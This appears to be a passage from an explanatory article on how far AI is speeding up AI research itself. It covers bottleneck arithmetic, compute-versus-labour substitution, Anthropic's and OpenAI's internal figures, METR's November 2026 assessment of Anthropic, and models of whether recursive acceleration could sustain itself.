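The calculation above assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed. A project that took 100 days now takes 20 + 80/10 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI needed no time, the human work would still take 20 days, so the project can never go more than five times as fast.

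If an AI does 80% of the work on a project at ten times human speed and the project takes 28 days, doubling the AI's speed cuts the time to 24 days. Raising its share of the work to 90% instead cuts the time to 19 days. This is why *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes between progress that gets more research from the same computing power and progress that shrinks the share of tasks only people can do. The second kind matters most near full automation.

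Some tasks are likely to stay with people longer than others. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says that a system can check its ideas immediately in games, mathematics and coding, but not in most real situations. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects "lossy" self-improvement, in which friction builds up as models become more complex. Business Standard reports both views, but neither includes an estimate of the share of tasks that will resist automation.

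Uneven progress can also limit the results of research. Suppose a training run spends half its computing power on each of two processes and AI can improve only the second. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 55, and further improvements to that process can never bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, because acceleration stops once the part AI can improve accounts for little of the total. They expect AI to help more with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, than with designing new kinds of network.

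### The dispute over computing power

Computing power could be the tightest limit, because AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If AI produced a hundred times as many ideas but the number of chips stayed the same, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

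*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily research labour can replace computing power. A laboratory can make up for fewer experiments by thinking harder about each one when σ is high, but it needs labour and computing power in fixed proportions when σ is zero. In that case, if each researcher needs 1,000 chips and the laboratory has 100,000, a hundred researchers can use all the chips and hiring more would add nothing to the laboratory's output.

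In their first model, Whitfill and Wu found that labour and computing power replace each other easily. In their second, they accounted for the growing computing power needed for experiments on the largest models, and estimated that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, is close to zero, meaning that neither can easily replace the other. AI labour could therefore keep speeding up the work if researchers can learn what they need from small networks instead of experiments near full size. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on computing and wages, and in a later paper with Cunningham and others, they call their findings inconclusive.

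More chips would ease the limit, and revenue from better AI can help pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop and expect it to work more slowly than improvements in software. The startup Ricursive Intelligence is trying to shorten chip design from one or two years to a few days, but factories would still have to make the chips.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

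Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its production systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that employees in a survey of 130 typically reported a fourfold gain in output. Anthropic says these figures probably overstate the true gain. The amount of code is also a poor measure of research, since an agent can write long programs that achieve little.

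Kwa (2026), of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated what eight times as much code might mean for research. He argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His colleagues disagree about the assumptions, and outsiders cannot easily check the one about quality. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave lower guesses, with low confidence, of about 1.55 times for research labour as a whole and 1.75 times for its engineering.

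Employees' own estimates are also weak evidence because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR (2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. Today's agents are much better, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still make the same mistake.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, up from under 1% in February. The Los Angeles Times explains that Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. According to Anthropic's post, its own models produced the ratings. The remaining work may still be a bottleneck, because the tasks Claude leads may be routine and the others may take most of the time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards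 Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated the trend to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. That forecast assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to hand over than the first.

OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the intern's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

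Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap between engineering and research in a small outside test. They gave agents the questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents handled the engineering, but the authors rejected both of the resulting studies. Salvaggio stresses that the agents did not use feedback well and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. It is harder to recognise that a research idea should be abandoned than that code runs. Two studies are very little evidence about AI research in general, and the models were older than those Anthropic now uses internally.

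### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and did about 15 interviews. Its report came out on 5 November. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces METR's summary in German, and thezvi quotes much of it in English.

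METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It based this conclusion mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

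It is harder to establish how much of this came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed, again with great uncertainty, that AI use accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that means 80% of the extra progress, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One candidate is reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models.

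Anthropic's staff gave far higher numbers. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts this at double the earlier figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but they do not necessarily contradict its own estimate, because if AI made half the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go about 1.8 times as fast.

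The staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them and did little of the research by itself. As METR understood it, AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw signs that it might soon. In the numbered loop above, people therefore still do most of step 4 and much of the thinking behind steps 2 and 3.

### How METR's figure differs from Anthropic's

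Anthropic had already published lower estimates. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. Infobae explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because METR also included new models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these models finished training between July and October 2026.

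The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within the uncertainty. The additional, internal models matter more for the shape of the trend, because they make it much less plausible that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. As thezvi observes, someone could argue that from the released models alone. Nobody outside the lab can test the internal models, however. The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 cover much the same period using growing sets of models, and the first was only a lower limit, so the sequence doesn't show that the pace is rising.

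In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample and its wording, and said that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. According to NDTV, METR later read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

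The size of the speed-up matters under Anthropic's own rules, which count a doubling as "dramatic acceleration", according to Redwood Research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed this threshold. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it is hard to say exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would report on where it stands against its policy.

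Outsiders cannot check METR's assessment, which is its greatest weakness. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended this by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Salvaggio overstates the link between the two organizations by calling the report "commissioned by Anthropic". Anthropic invited METR, but METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. AI companies do give it access to their models.

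The index could mislead in either direction. It covers tasks with answers that a program or a model can grade, and Salvaggio notes that laboratories now train models on such tasks in particular, so scores may rise faster than usefulness. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and that the index had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

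### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

A doubling of the pace of research could be a one-time gain, like the one a compiler gets from compiling itself. Anthropic may have gone from little AI help to a lot, and the benefit may now level off. The acceleration can sustain itself only if the faster research produces models that speed up research further.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this as a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. Suppose a 10% improvement in one model leads to an extra 8% in the next and 6.4% in the one after. The reproduction number is then 0.8, and the total gain approaches 50%. If the number were 1.2, the gains would be 10%, 12%, 14.4% and so on. It depends on how strongly better models help research, how well improvements carry over to successors, and how quickly further progress gets harder. Progress can be fast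 even while the number is below 1, for instance because a company keeps buying chips. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices a change of pace.

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three factors multiply to more than 1. The first is the return to research, the counterpart of r. The second is the percentage by which research effort grows when AI capability grows by 1%, and the third is the percentage by which capability grows when software quality grows by 1%. The simple model with r sets the last two to 1. But if a 10% rise in capability adds only 3% to research effort, because people and experiments still limit the work, the second factor is 0.3. With r at 2 and the third factor at 1, the product is 2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.6, so the loop does not sustain itself even though r is well above 1.

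Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation with real data also falls below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual increase at about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Engineers may misjudge this, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the uncertainty in both the data and the model as vast. The figure had been rising, however, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

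This calculation, from September, does not contradict METR's finding in November, because Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if staff and computing power stopped growing, while METR measured a company where both were still growing. METR ruled out only that growth in training compute had sped up. It also saw no bottleneck in ideas, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about several of these limits during the assessment and was not confident in the result.

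Acceleration could also be limited to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the skills that improve training software from the broader skills that make AI useful in the economy. A laboratory's models might get better rapidly at work on training software, where experiments produce results quickly, and more slowly at the broader skills. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, so it does not rule this out.

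Better data could narrow the disagreement without revealing how the models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast their training is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Researchers could use several years of these figures to estimate how much each better model adds to the next, after accounting for growth in staff and chips.
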